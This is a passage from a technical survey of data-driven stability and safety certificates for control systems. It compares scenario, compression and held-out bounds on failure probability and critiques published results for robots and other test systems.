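For the two-dimensional motor, the method's 257,149 samples took about 12 minutes of computation, while Rickard and colleagues' 1,000 trajectories took about a second. The sample counts are not directly comparable, because each trajectory contains many pairs of successive states. If each had 100 steps, as in the paper's main example, the 1,000 trajectories would contain 100,000 pairs, and the saving in data would be less than threefold.

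The result for the four-dimensional system was far worse, and even 10¹⁹ samples gave no useful confidence. Doubling the dimension should roughly square the number of samples needed, from 257,149 to about 6.6 × 10¹⁰, so the ratio K/m must also have been much less favourable than for the motor.

*Data-Driven Stability Verification of Homogeneous Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Lavaei, Mohajerin Esfahani and Zamani) applies a similar approach to Lyapunov functions, but only for homogeneous systems, where scaling the state scales the dynamics in a fixed way. This structure can remove the hole around the target. If scaling the state by any factor scales the next state by the same factor, then a quadratic V that decreases at every point of one sphere decreases everywhere. Samari and colleagues classify methods that exploit structure separately from those based on random sampling and on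 Lipschitz constants.

### Certificates without a failure probability

The argument can be made without probability if the samples cover the region with known spacing. In *Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, Montenegro G., Leudo and Sanfelice extend it to hybrid systems, whose states flow continuously but can also jump, as when a robot arm strikes a surface. They choose samples so that every state outside a small ball around the target is within a distance τ of a sample. They then require V to decrease by more than Kτ at every sample, as in Richards and colleagues' grid check, with separate Lipschitz constants and margins for flow and jumps.

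A steep V makes it easier to achieve a large margin but also raises K. Montenegro G. and colleagues therefore limit the network's steepness during training. They note that the problem may have no solution when the samples are sparse or the dynamics change quickly from state to state. The number of samples needed also quickly becomes prohibitive as the dimension grows. Covering a ball of radius 1 with τ = 0.01 takes at least 10,000 samples in two dimensions and 10¹² in six.

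They report successful certificates for three systems with two state variables: an oscillator, a pendulum in discrete time, and an arm that strikes a surface. The numbers for the pendulum are inconsistent. With τ = 0.02 and K = 2.94, the margin must exceed 0.059, and they report 0.161. They conclude that V decreases everywhere except within 0.021 of the target. To cover the states at that distance, at least one sample must lie within 0.041 of the target. Their bound on the network implies that V is at most 0.006 at that sample, so V cannot fall by 0.161 without becoming negative.

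The theorem is unaffected, but the excluded ball must be larger than reported. With the same constants, V is large enough to fall by 0.059 only at samples more than 0.13 from the target, so the ball's radius must be at least 0.11. As in Boffi and colleagues' theorem, V is roughly quadratic near the target, so the radius shrinks only as the square root of the spacing.

In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) give a method for engineers who cannot choose their samples. It starts from a fixed set of states with measured velocities and a Lipschitz constant M for the dynamics. At any other state x, the velocity differs from the one measured at a sample xᵢ by at most M|x − xᵢ|. Each sample therefore confines the velocity at x to a ball, and the true velocity lies where all the balls overlap. They search for a V, made of flat pieces, that decreases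 under every velocity in the overlap. This search is a convex problem even if the dynamics are nonlinear.

In the cubic system, M = 2 is a valid constant between −1 and 1. A sample at x = 0.5 has velocity −0.375, which guarantees inward motion for x between about 0.31 and 0.69. A sample at 0.01 has velocity of about −0.01 and covers only about 0.005 to 0.015. Every sample's interval stops short of the target, so no finite number of samples can cover all the points leading up to it. Tacchi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that trajectories starting in a small region around the target are already known to converge. Their method then enlarges that region.

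| Method | Data | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boffi and colleagues, Lyapunov theorem | Trajectories from uniform starts | Steepness limits and incremental stability | Decrease outside a ball and away from the edge, with a stated confidence |
| Nejati and colleagues | Random states and their successors | Lipschitz constants and a known sampling distribution | Safety from every start, with a stated confidence |
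| Montenegro G. and colleagues | Velocities or jumps at closely spaced states | Lipschitz constants and a speed limit | Convergence to a neighbourhood of the target |
| Tacchi and colleagues | Any fixed set of states and velocities | A Lipschitz constant and a region known to converge | Convergence to the target |

### Which assumptions data can check

The experimenter can enforce or check some of these assumptions. In a simulator, it is easy to sample the starting states uniformly. The steepness of V can also be bounded, because the network is known. Montenegro G. and colleagues compute a bound by semidefinite programming that is tighter than the one obtained by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices.

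Recordings can refute a proposed Lipschitz constant, which bounds the steepness of the dynamics, but cannot confirm it. Montenegro G. and colleagues derive the constants in their examples from the equations. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) instead describes estimating the constant by sampling many pairs of states, fitting an extreme-value distribution to the steepest slopes, and taking the endpoint of that distribution. Confidence in the final certificate then depends on the quality of the fit. The paper also points out a circularity, since the constant depends on the certificate and the program that computes the certificate needs the constant.

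Rickard and colleagues' four-dimensional system shows how an estimated Lipschitz constant can be wrong. Its equations contain the term 0.001√|x₁|, whose slope grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero, so the dynamics have no Lipschitz constant if the region includes states with x₁ = 0. The slope exceeds 1 only where |x₁| is below 0.00000025. Random samples would almost certainly miss those states, and the fit would still return a finite number.

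The assumption of incremental stability already contains much of the conclusion. If the target lies in X, staying at the target is a trajectory, so no other trajectory can get farther from the target than C times its initial distance, which is Lyapunov stability. If the permitted distance between trajectories also shrinks to zero over time, the assumption includes convergence. The theorem then adds an explicit V with a known decay rate, which is useful for building a controller but is not independent evidence of stability.

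Recorded pairs of trajectories can disprove a proposed C but cannot prove it. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant K, the gap between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most e^(KT) over a recording of finite length T, so C can be set to that factor. With K = 2 and T = 8 seconds, it is about nine million. Since R grows with the square root of C, this value would make the uncertified ball about 3,000 times as wide as with C = 1.

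It is better to drop incremental stability and apply the theorem only at the starts. Smoothness then implies that V decreases throughout the inner part of X, outside the ball. If some region V(x) ≤ ρ contains the ball and fits inside that part, trajectories cannot leave the region, and they converge to the smallest such region around the ball. This argument does not assume stability, but it still needs a limit on the steepness of q, and therefore of the unknown dynamics. Boffi and colleagues also point to a conceptually similar earlier theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky on "almost Lyapunov functions", but they adopted incremental stability because it makes the proof much simpler and the constants explicit.

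The theorem for contraction metrics has no comparable shortcut when only trajectories are available. It assumes that the system contracts, and its threshold depends on the second derivatives of the dynamics and on how unevenly the unknown metric weights different directions. An engineer who could supply these quantities would already know that the system contracts, and would need the learned metric only for design.

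## Bounds computed from the training data after learning

The theorems so far need constants that an engineer can rarely supply, such as the steepness of unknown dynamics, and the general theorem for neural networks is vacuous at any realistic number of trajectories. Another family of bounds avoids both problems by using the number of training trajectories that the learned certificate depends on. The number of weights limits this count in advance when the search is convex, but for a neural network the training algorithm has to track it.

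### Convex searches and the scenario approach

Suppose a certificate has d adjustable weights and every recorded trajectory imposes constraints that are convex in those weights, as in Boffi and colleagues' search for polynomial metrics. The solver returns the smallest weights that satisfy all the constraints. If there are two weights, the permitted values form a region of the plane, and the solution is its closest point to the origin. At most two trajectories determine this point, and deleting any of the others does not change it. With d weights, at most d trajectories determine the solution. Each trajectory counts once, even if it contributes 400 constraints.

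The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, turns this observation into a bound. If we set aside one of N + 1 trajectories at random and learn a certificate from the other N, the certificate can fail on the held-out trajectory only if including that trajectory would have changed the solution. The held-out trajectory must then be one of the d or fewer that determine the solution for all N + 1. Because the trajectories are exchangeable, the probability of this is at most d/(N + 1). In the cubic example with one adjustable number, the outermost start alone determined the certificate, so the same reasoning gave 1/(n + 1).

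That figure is an average over datasets, and a bound with confidence 1 − β has to be larger. Samari and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For d = 50 and β = 10⁻⁵, the bound on the failure probability is 12.3% at N = 1,000 and 1.23% at N = 10,000. The paper also gives a sharper condition, which requires the chance of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each with success probability ε, to be at most β. This lowers the two bounds to about 8.5% and 0.86%.

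Neither condition involves a margin, a Lipschitz constant or the dimension of the state. With every constant set to one, the general theorem would give a vacuous bound of about 16 for 50 weights and 1,000 trajectories. Raising the confidence also takes few extra trajectories, because β enters only through its logarithm. The number of trajectories needed still depends on the number of weights. For the six-dimensional metric with 588 weights, the simple formula is vacuous below about 1,200 trajectories and reaches 1% at about 120,000.

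### Compression sets

When training is not convex, the learned certificate can depend on more trajectories than those whose constraints hold with equality at the end. A trajectory whose constraint the final network satisfies easily may have changed the weights early on, and without it training might have ended at different weights. It is therefore more useful to consider a compression set, which is a subset of the training trajectories from which the algorithm would have learned the same certificate.

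A small compression set bounds the failure probability because the remaining trajectories serve as a test. Suppose five of 1,000 trajectories are enough to reproduce the certificate, and the certificate satisfies its condition on the other 995. Those 995 had no influence on the certificate, so one with a failure probability above ε would satisfy the condition on all of them with probability below (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁵. Since we learn which five matter only after seeing the data, the bound must allow for all 8 × 10¹² ways of choosing five trajectories from 1,000, and for other sizes of compression set. With β = 10⁻⁵, the resulting bound is 4.7%. The argument does not rely on convexity or the number of weights.

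Marco Campi and Simone Garatti sharpened this bound in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) for algorithms with a property called preference. If such an algorithm selects the compression set T from a dataset, it selects T again when any of the trajectories outside T are removed.

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a short proof by counting. Call a selected set of k trajectories bad if adding a new trajectory to it would change the selection with probability above ε(k). Let p(k, m) be the probability that the algorithm, given the first m trajectories, selects exactly the first k of them and that this set is bad. Two facts about p(k, m) are enough:

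- Any other k trajectories are equally likely to form a bad selection, because the data are exchangeable. The total probability of a bad selection from m trajectories is therefore the sum of C(m, k) p(k, m) over k, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k out of m. This sum cannot exceed 1.
- When trajectory m + 1 arrives, preference implies that the first k stay selected only if they were selected before and the newcomer does not change the selection. Hence p(k, m + 1) ≤ (1 − ε(k)) p(k, m).

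A bad set thus becomes less likely to survive with each new trajectory. Working back from N gives p(k, m) ≥ p(k, N)/(1 − ε(k))^(N−m). Insert this into the first fact, add up the results for m = 0 to N − 1, and choose ε(k) as the solution of

Σ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^(−(N−m)) = N/β, with the sum running over m = k, …, N − 1.

The probability of a bad selection from all N trajectories is then at most β. Paccagnan and Tirlea also construct a distribution and an algorithm that come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no tighter bound holds under the preference assumption alone.

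Rickard and colleagues use a slightly looser version, taken from a theorem that limits the probability from below as well as above. For β = 10⁻⁵ it gives these bounds:

| Trajectories in the compression set | Bound at N = 1,000 | Bound at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.37% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.97% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 38.2% | 4.0% |

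With a compression set of fixed size, ten times the data lowers the bound about tenfold. If the compression set grows in proportion to the data, the bound levels off at k/N, the ratio of the compression set's size to the number of training examples. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove that every valid bound of this kind must contain the term k/N, and that the margin above it need be no larger than a constant times 1/√N, the same rate as for estimating the probability of a fixed event from a sample.

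### A training algorithm that keeps its own count

Finding the smallest compression set by retraining on every subset would take too long. Ordinary gradient descent on the summed loss does not help, because every trajectory affects the weights, so the only compression set may be the full dataset, which gives a bound of 100%. Rickard and colleagues therefore designed a training algorithm that computes its updates from only a few trajectories and records which ones it has used.

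Their loss is that of the worst trajectory, and training always starts from the same initial weights. The algorithm keeps a list C, which is empty at first. At each step it works as follows:

1. It finds the trajectory in C with the largest loss and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
2. It looks among all trajectories for ones whose loss is at least as large and whose gradient points the opposite way, or at right angles.
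3. If there is such a trajectory, it takes a step along that trajectory's gradient and adds the trajectory to C. Otherwise it steps along the gradient from C.

The second item keeps C small. A trajectory may have a larger loss than any in C, but if its gradient points in roughly the same direction as the one from C, a step taken for C also lowers its loss, so the algorithm doesn't need to add it. Every step uses the gradient of a trajectory in C, so rerunning the training on C alone would take the same steps.

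The published algorithm's stopping rule does not quite fit this argument. Training stops when the worst loss over all the trajectories stops improving, and a rerun on C alone could stop at a different step. Training for a fixed number of steps would remove this problem.

If the certificate fails on a new trajectory, including that trajectory in training would have produced a different certificate and therefore a different compression set. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new trajectory changes the compression set is at most ε(k), so the theorem follows.

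If the loss is still positive when training stops, Rickard and colleagues discard the trajectories in C and retrain in rounds, as described earlier. The discarded trajectories still belong to the compression set because the algorithm needs them to determine what to remove, and therefore which data the later rounds start from. The certificate may also fail on them. Each one therefore increases k, which raises the bound.

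### Reachability, safety and stability

Rickard and colleagues train certificates showing that a trajectory reaches a goal set within a given number of steps, avoids an unsafe set, or both. They do not train Lyapunov functions. The safety certificates are barrier certificates, like those of Nejati and colleagues.

The argument also applies to stability because the theorem treats the condition as one that each trajectory either satisfies or violates. The condition can be that V rises slowly enough, or that V decreases at rate η at every recorded step outside a small ball around the target. For a contraction metric, each sample would be a pair of neighbouring trajectories. The bound would then limit the failure probability, as defined for Lyapunov functions and metrics, up to the end of the recording.

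A Lyapunov function is easier to check than a barrier certificate in one respect, because the Lyapunov networks described earlier are positive by construction and only their decrease along trajectories needs data. A barrier certificate must also separate the initial set from the unsafe set, and Rickard and colleagues check this at densely spaced points without proving that it holds between them.

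### Results with 1,000 trajectories

The main test system is linear with two state variables, and each trajectory lasts 100 steps. Rickard and colleagues trained on 1,000 trajectories, repeated each experiment five times with new data, and used β = 10⁻⁵. The table gives averages. The compression set sizes are approximate and come from solving the theorem's equation for k.

| Certificate | Bound on failure | Observed failures | Compression set | Computing time |
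|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 2.6% | 0 | 5 | 4.4 hours |
| Safety | 4.4% | 0 | 15 | 2.1 hours |
| Reaching the goal safely | 3.5% | 0 | 9 | 4.1 hours |
| Safety, eight state variables | 1.9% | Not reported | 1 or 2 | 0.3 seconds |
| Safety, partly unsafe system | 38.7% | 1.3% (of the property) | 300 | 9 hours |

These bounds are small enough to be useful. With 1,000 trajectories, none of the bounds based on counting a network's weights could be that small. These bounds also depend on how hard the problem is, not on how many dimensions it has. The eight-dimensional system has the smallest bound and took a fraction of a second, probably because its initial and unsafe sets are easy to separate. In the two-dimensional system, trajectories move towards the unsafe set before turning away, so the algorithm had to discard and retrain repeatedly.

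The partly unsafe system is the same two-dimensional one with a larger unsafe set, which some trajectories enter. No certificate can be valid for all of its starting states, so methods that require every trajectory to be safe do not apply. The compression approach still gives a bound of 38.7%, but this is loose, since only 1.3% of fresh trajectories were unsafe.

The discarding procedure accounts for most of that gap. About 13 of 1,000 trajectories would be expected to enter the unsafe set, but the algorithm removes its entire compression set at every round, including trajectories that a valid certificate could have satisfied. By the end, about 300 trajectories count towards k, so k/N is about 30%, and by Garatti and Campi's result no better analysis of the same count could give a bound below k/N. Rickard and colleagues suggest using more data and discarding further, which would take even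 longer to compute.

### Testing the property without a certificate

Rickard and colleagues' direct check of the specification, described earlier, doesn't use a certificate. For the two-dimensional system, it took between 2.5 and 6 seconds and gave a bound of 1.1%, lower than all three certificate bounds. The paper also gives this bound as 1.825%, but the formula for a function fixed in advance gives 1.14%. For the partly unsafe system, the direct bound was 3.8%, about a tenth of the certificate bound.

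The bound from a certificate is only slightly looser than the bound from a direct test when the compression set is small. Rickard and colleagues compared the two bounds over a range of dataset sizes and found that the difference became marginal for large N. Whether the looser bound is acceptable depends on what the certificate is for. A direct test produces only a number, whereas a learned V can also help design a new controller. However, the bound does not cover the closed loop with that new controller.

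### Between the recorded instants

Like the earlier bounds, the theorem covers only the recorded instants of a trajectory. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) also covers the times between them by imposing stricter conditions at the recorded instants.

They replace dV/dt with the change in V between consecutive readings divided by the time between them, which is the average of dV/dt over that interval. No separate estimate of the velocity is needed. The true dV/dt can exceed its average by at most

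d = τ F (G K + F H).

Here τ is the longest gap between readings, F is the maximum speed, G is the largest norm of V's gradient, and K and H are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the gradient, respectively. If the averages satisfy the condition by a margin of d, the condition holds at every instant, and the earlier bound applies to complete trajectories.

In the cubic system with V = x² and |x| ≤ 0.5, F is 0.375, G and K are 1, and H is 2. With readings every 0.02 seconds, d is about 0.013. V decreases faster than this only where |x| exceeds about 0.08, so a Lyapunov version would have to exclude a small neighbourhood of the target. The condition for a safety certificate is easier to meet because the certificate's value may rise slightly.

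The extension again needs a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics, but the constant only has to cover the short stretch between one reading of a trajectory and the next. Halving the time between readings halves d. The number of trajectories needed does not grow exponentially with the dimension, unlike the number of samples needed when the constant has to cover the gaps between sampled states. The method is somewhat circular, because d depends on the trained network and training must continue until the loss is below −d. Rickard and colleagues handle this by either recomputing d during training or bounding it in advance over a permitted set of weights.

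On a jet-engine model with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories and six minutes of computing gave a bound of 1.5% at 99% confidence. A second test, on a system with four state variables, used only 100 trajectories and gave a bound of 21.5% at the stricter confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵. This system contains a square-root term like the one discussed earlier, so if the region includes states with x₁ = 0, the dynamics have no Lipschitz constant and the 21.5% bound applies only to the recorded instants.

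### Pick-to-Learn

Rickard and colleagues had to design a special form of gradient descent. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, describe a procedure that wraps around any training method, including one whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Applied to certificates, it would run as follows:

1. Start with an empty training set T and an initial certificate chosen without looking at the data.
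2. Among the trajectories outside T, find the one that violates the condition most, for example the one with the largest h(ξ, V).
3. Add it to T and train a new certificate on T alone.
4. Repeat until every trajectory outside T satisfies the condition.

The final T is a compression set. It has the preference property because removing a trajectory that never had the worst violation in any round doesn't change the result. The bound on the failure probability is ε(k), the solution of Paccagnan and Tirlea's equation, where k is the size of T. If T contains five of 1,000 trajectories, the failure probability is at most 2.6% at β = 10⁻⁵.

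The certificate may violate its condition on the trajectories in T, since they already count towards k. This avoids a problem with the hinge loss, which often leaves small violations that the general theorem does not allow. Retraining at every round takes less computation than it might seem, because the early rounds use very little data and each round can start from the previous network. A round can also add several trajectories at once, with a similar guarantee.

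An extended version can stop before it has removed all violations. Its k is the number of trajectories in T plus the number outside T on which the final certificate fails. This would suit the partly unsafe system, where discarding accounted for most of the 300 trajectories in the compression set. If ten trajectories were enough to train a certificate and it failed on 15 others, k would be 25 and the bound about 6%, though training may need more than ten. No one appears to have tried this on that system.

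An engineer can also let the procedure run, record the certificate after every round and keep the one with the lowest bound. With up to 1,000 candidates, each bound must hold with β = 10⁻⁸ for the chosen one to hold with β = 10⁻⁵. For k = 5, this raises the bound from 2.6% to 3.4%. The same correction applies when an engineer tries several network sizes or learning rates on the same data and reports the best result.

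Paccagnan and colleagues compare several other bounds. Conformal prediction and testing on held-out trajectories both need data that could otherwise be used for training. PAC-Bayes bounds allow training on all the data, but in their usual form they apply to a certificate drawn at random from a learned distribution. They also add a penalty that grows as this distribution gets further from one chosen beforehand. In the classical form that Paccagnan and colleagues quote, the bound exceeds the observed failure rate by at least 8.8 percentage points at N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, even if the penalty is zero.

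Paccagnan and colleagues demonstrate Pick-to-Learn on reachable sets and on optimal, safe and robust control. It is not yet known how many trajectories the method would select for a Lyapunov function or a contraction metric, and the usefulness of the bound depends entirely on that number.

### Fitting only the last layer

Training a neural network becomes a convex problem if only its last layer is trained. The output is then V(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x), where the functions φⱼ come from the fixed earlier layers. Both V and its rate of change are linear in the weights θ. *Training with Hard Constraints* uses this to apply the scenario approach to neural certificates again, for systems with random noise and known equations.

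The method first trains the whole network as usual. It then samples states, freezes the earlier layers and solves a linear programme for the last layer. The constraints require V to be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 where the machine may start, at least c in the unsafe set, and decreasing on average elsewhere outside the goal. The programme maximises c because a valid certificate proves that the machine reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/c. The sampled states must be independent of the data used to train the frozen layers, or the guarantee would not account for that training.

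For a ten-dimensional system, a million sampled states and 94 seconds of computing gave a certificate whose conditions fail on at most 0.013% of states, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. This bound agrees with the sharper scenario condition; the simple formula would give about 0.017%. With 100,000 sampled states, the bound was 0.13%. The last step of fitting was needed because, in every case, the network from ordinary training violated a constraint on at least one sampled state.

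The certificate would prove a success probability of 99.9994% if its conditions held everywhere, but the method allows them to fail on a set of unknown location and does not establish what happens inside it. In ten dimensions, a set of such small probability can be large. The domain is 200 units wide in each direction, and a cube about 85 units wide could fit within the permitted 0.013%. The violating set could completely surround the initial set, which is only 10 units wide, and every run would then have to cross it. The 99.9994% guarantee therefore depends on the violating set being harmless.

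Sampling whole trajectories would avoid this weakness. When the velocity is known or recorded, ∇V·ẋ is also linear in the last layer's weights, so each trajectory could serve as one convex constraint in a search for a Lyapunov function. With 65 weights and 10,000 trajectories, the simple scenario formula gives a failure probability of at most 1.5% at β = 10⁻⁵, however many weights the frozen layers contain. The search is narrower, though, because it can only find certificates that combine features learned in an earlier round of training.

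## Experiments on held-out trajectories from the same system

A held-out test works with any training method, whereas a compression set gives a useful bound only if training depends on few trajectories and records which ones. The experimenter sets some trajectories aside, trains on the rest, and counts how many of the held-out trajectories violate the certificate's condition. The resulting bound does not depend on the number of weights, the margin, the dimension of the state or any Lipschitz constant.

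### From a count of failures to a bound

The test trajectories have no influence on training, so the simple formula for a function fixed in advance applies again. If all m test trajectories pass and δ is the accepted chance of a false bound, the bound on the failure probability is

ε = 1 − δ^(1/m).

At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the bound is 37% after 10 test trajectories without a failure, 4.5% after 100, 0.46% after 1,000 and 0.046% after 10,000. Even a perfect certificate cannot get a smaller bound from the same number of trajectories. A bound of 1% requires at least 459 trajectories without a failure. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) uses the same closed form in proofs about compression sets, where the examples outside the set serve as the test.

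If k of the m trajectories fail, the bound is the largest ε for which k or fewer failures still have a probability of at least δ:

Σ C(m, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(m−j) ≥ δ, with the sum running over j = 0, …, k.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this binomial bound "essentially, perfectly tight". It also has two approximations that are easier to compute. With q = k/m for the observed failure rate, the relative-entropy version solves

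q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) = ln(1/δ)/m

for ε above q. The square-root version is looser:

ε = q + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The square-root term does not account for the shrinking of sampling error as the failure rate approaches zero, so this version of the bound is loosest for good certificates. The table compares it with the exact bound for 1,000 test trajectories and δ = 0.01.

| Failures in 1,000 | Exact binomial bound | Square-root bound |
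|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 0.66% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 6.8% | 9.8% |

Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the observed failure rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When no failures occur, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval would put the certificate's failure rate at exactly zero, however few trials were run.

The bound is valid only if the engineer chooses the certificate before seeing the test results. If the engineer tests 100 networks on the same 1,000 trajectories and keeps one that never fails, the earlier correction for choosing among candidates raises the bound from 0.46% to 0.92%. This correction applies only if all 100 networks were fixed before the test. If the engineer retrains a network to remove failures seen in the test, the new certificate needs new test trajectories.

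Holding data out also leaves less for training, which matters most when trajectories are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) tested whether PAC-Bayes bounds, which use all the data for training, do better on small datasets. On synthetic one-dimensional classification problems, the binomial held-out bound was still tighter. Compression bounds can compete with held-out bounds when the compression set is small. For example, a compression set of five out of 1,000 trajectories gave a bound of 2.6% at β = 10⁻⁵, and a held-out test would need about 440 trajectories without a failure to match it.

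### A four-legged robot recovering from a push

The largest of these experiments is Boffi and colleagues' test on a simulated Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. A random horizontal push hits the robot at time zero, and a hand-tuned feedback controller returns it to a standing position. Boffi and colleagues recorded 200 steps of 0.002 seconds each, or 0.4 seconds in all, and trained a discrete-time Lyapunov function with the relaxed decrease condition described earlier.

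A test trajectory counted as a failure if it violated the relaxed condition at any of its 199 transitions. The 10,000 test trajectories contain about two million checks, but the bound uses 10,000 as the number of trials because transitions within one trajectory are not independent.

Boffi and colleagues repeated training and testing 30 times. With 50,000 training trajectories, the median upper bound on the failure probability was 1.11% at 99% confidence. They used a Chernoff bound from Langford's tutorial. It must have been a sharper version than the square-root one, which cannot give less than 1.5% with 10,000 trials. Under the relative-entropy version, 1.11% corresponds to about 81 failures, an observed rate of 0.8%. The exact binomial bound for 81 failures is only slightly lower, at 1.04%.

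This figure is based on 60,000 trajectories in total. Since engineers may not have a separate test set, Boffi and colleagues also split the 50,000 trajectories into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. The median bound rose to 1.99%, which corresponds to about 71 failures in the 5,000 test trajectories, or 1.4%.

The smaller test set explains little of this increase. At the original failure rate of 0.8%, 5,000 trials would have given a bound of about 1.3%. Losing a tenth of the training data should also have little effect, since a failure probability that falls as 1/n would rise only from 0.8% to 0.9%. The cause of the rest of the increase is unclear.

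The medians describe a typical training run. About half of the 30 runs ended with a bound above 1.11%, and an engineer who trains one network has to use that network's bound.

### A contraction metric in six dimensions

The second experiment tests a contraction metric on a gradient flow, a system that always moves in the direction in which some function L falls fastest. Here

L(x) = |x|² + Σ xᵢ²xⱼ², with the sum running over all i ≠ j,

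and x has six components. Boffi and colleagues learned the metric by convex optimisation from up to 4,000 samples. Each was a pair of neighbouring trajectories that passed the filter described earlier, and the bounds cover only such pairs. The separate test set contained 1,000. With 4,000 samples they reported three median bounds:

| What the test checks | Trained on | Tested on | Median bound | Approximate failures |
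|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps shrink at the required rate, in the recorded direction | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5.85% | 37 |
| The same condition, with a tenth of the data held out | 3,600 | 400 | 8.02% | 17 |
| Gaps shrink in every direction, at 99% of the required rate | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5.35% | 33 |

Inverting the relative-entropy formula gives the failure counts, which show that the increase from 5.85% to 8.02% is mostly due to the smaller test set. The observed failure rate rose only from 3.7% to about 4.3%, close to what a tenth less training data would cause if the rate is inversely proportional to the amount of training data.

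The third measurement tests contraction in the directions that the recorded pairs do not cover. Because the equations of this system are known, Boffi and colleagues could check the full contraction condition in all directions. The learned metric seldom met the condition at the full required rate, but it did so on about 97% of the test trajectories after they lowered that rate by 1%.

Accepting a slightly lower contraction rate may matter so much because the solver minimises the size of the weights subject to the constraints. Some constraints therefore hold with no margin, and a slightly different direction can violate the condition by a tiny amount. For most uses, a metric that contracts at 99% of the intended rate is just as good. The experiment also shows that a metric can pass a test on recorded pairs while failing the full condition on most trajectories.

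### Two joints of a real robot arm

Both experiments described so far ran in simulation. Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, learned a Lyapunov function from a physical UR5e, a six-jointed industrial arm, and tested it on held-out motions. The manufacturer's velocity controller, whose internal design they did not know, drove the arm. They considered two joints, with starting velocities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

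The certificate has the form V = eᵀPe, where e is the difference between the commanded and actual joint velocities. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units produces P, but the reported result is a single 2 × 2 matrix with three free parameters. Shen and colleagues searched for the fastest decay rate λ at which training still succeeded and settled on λ = 5.

Shen and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulated linear system, using ten trajectories. The network learned a V that decays at rate 1.5, and because the system's equations are known, they could confirm that it does so at every state. Even though this certificate never fails, ten test trajectories without a failure would only have shown that its failure probability is at most 37%.

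On the physical arm, sensor noise prevented V from satisfying the decay condition exactly. Shen and colleagues therefore relaxed it to

dV/dt ≤ −λV + ε,

where ε is now an allowance for noise and not a probability. They chose the smallest value that satisfied all 99 training samples, which was 0.0274. They then tested the relaxed condition on 499 unseen samples and reported that its failure probability is at most 7.39% at 99% confidence.

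Most of Shen and colleagues' 7.39% bound comes from the formula they used. For 499 trials, the square-root bound adds 6.79 percentage points to the observed failure rate, which was only 0.60% (three failures). The exact binomial bound for the same data is 2.0%, less than a third as large.

A failure rate near 0.6% is plausible for such a simple certificate. If V and λ had been fixed beforehand, ε would be the largest violation among 99 exchangeable samples. A new sample would exceed it only if it were the largest of all 100, which has probability 1%. Shen and colleagues fitted V to the same 99 samples, which could have raised the rate, but fitting only three numbers allows little overfitting.

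The relaxation has a larger effect on what the certificate proves. Under the relaxed condition, V is guaranteed to fall only while it is above ε/λ, about 0.0055. With the reported matrix, V can be this small while the velocity error is as large as 0.36 in the direction the matrix weights least, compared with starting velocities of at most 1 for each joint. So even on a trajectory that passes the test, the certificate proves only that the arm ends up roughly following its commands.

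Shen and colleagues used λ and ε to design a safety filter, which alters commands that would move the joints into forbidden regions. In demonstrations on the arm, the filter kept two wrist joints out of these regions at all four settings that stayed within the learned decay rate. At settings that exceeded λ and included no allowance for noise, the joints went slightly into the regions.

Their theoretical statement that the filtered system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, here 99%, is too strong. The 99% is the confidence in the held-out bound, which allows the decay condition to fail on up to 7.39% of motions.

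### Measured failure rates beside the theory

For the four-legged robot, the general theorem with all its constants set to one gave a vacuous bound of about 590, whereas the held-out test gave a bound of 1.11%. The network has about 23,000 weights and was trained on about 50,000 trajectories. The ratio of the two, 0.46, is already more than 50 times the observed failure rate. If the failure probability is d/n, where d is the effective number of parameters and n is the number of training trajectories, then d is about 400 for this network, so training evidently used far less of the network's flexibility than the theorem allows for.

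The gap is smaller for the contraction metric, where the search is convex and scenario bounds apply. Boffi and colleagues plotted such a bound beside their test results. For 588 weights and 4,000 samples, the sharper scenario condition bounds the failure rate at about 16% with 99% confidence, nearly three times the held-out bound. The scenario bound assumes that as many samples determine the solution as there are weights, but the observed failure rate of 3.7% suggests the number is nearer 150.

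| Certificate | Weights | Bound from the number of weights | Held-out bound | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, Lyapunov function | About 23,000 | Vacuous | 1.11% | 0.8% |
| Gradient flow, contraction metric | 588 | About 16% | 5.85% | 3.7% |

These measurements do not establish whether the failure probability falls as 1/n up to logarithmic factors, as the theory predicts. Boffi and colleagues plotted the robot's results for 10,000 to 50,000 training trajectories and the metric's for up to 4,000 samples, and they report that the metric's failure rate decreases with more data. But the vertical axes run from 0 to 1, so 1% and 2% look almost the same, and they give exact values only for the largest datasets. A plot of the failure rate against n on logarithmic axes would show the exponent.

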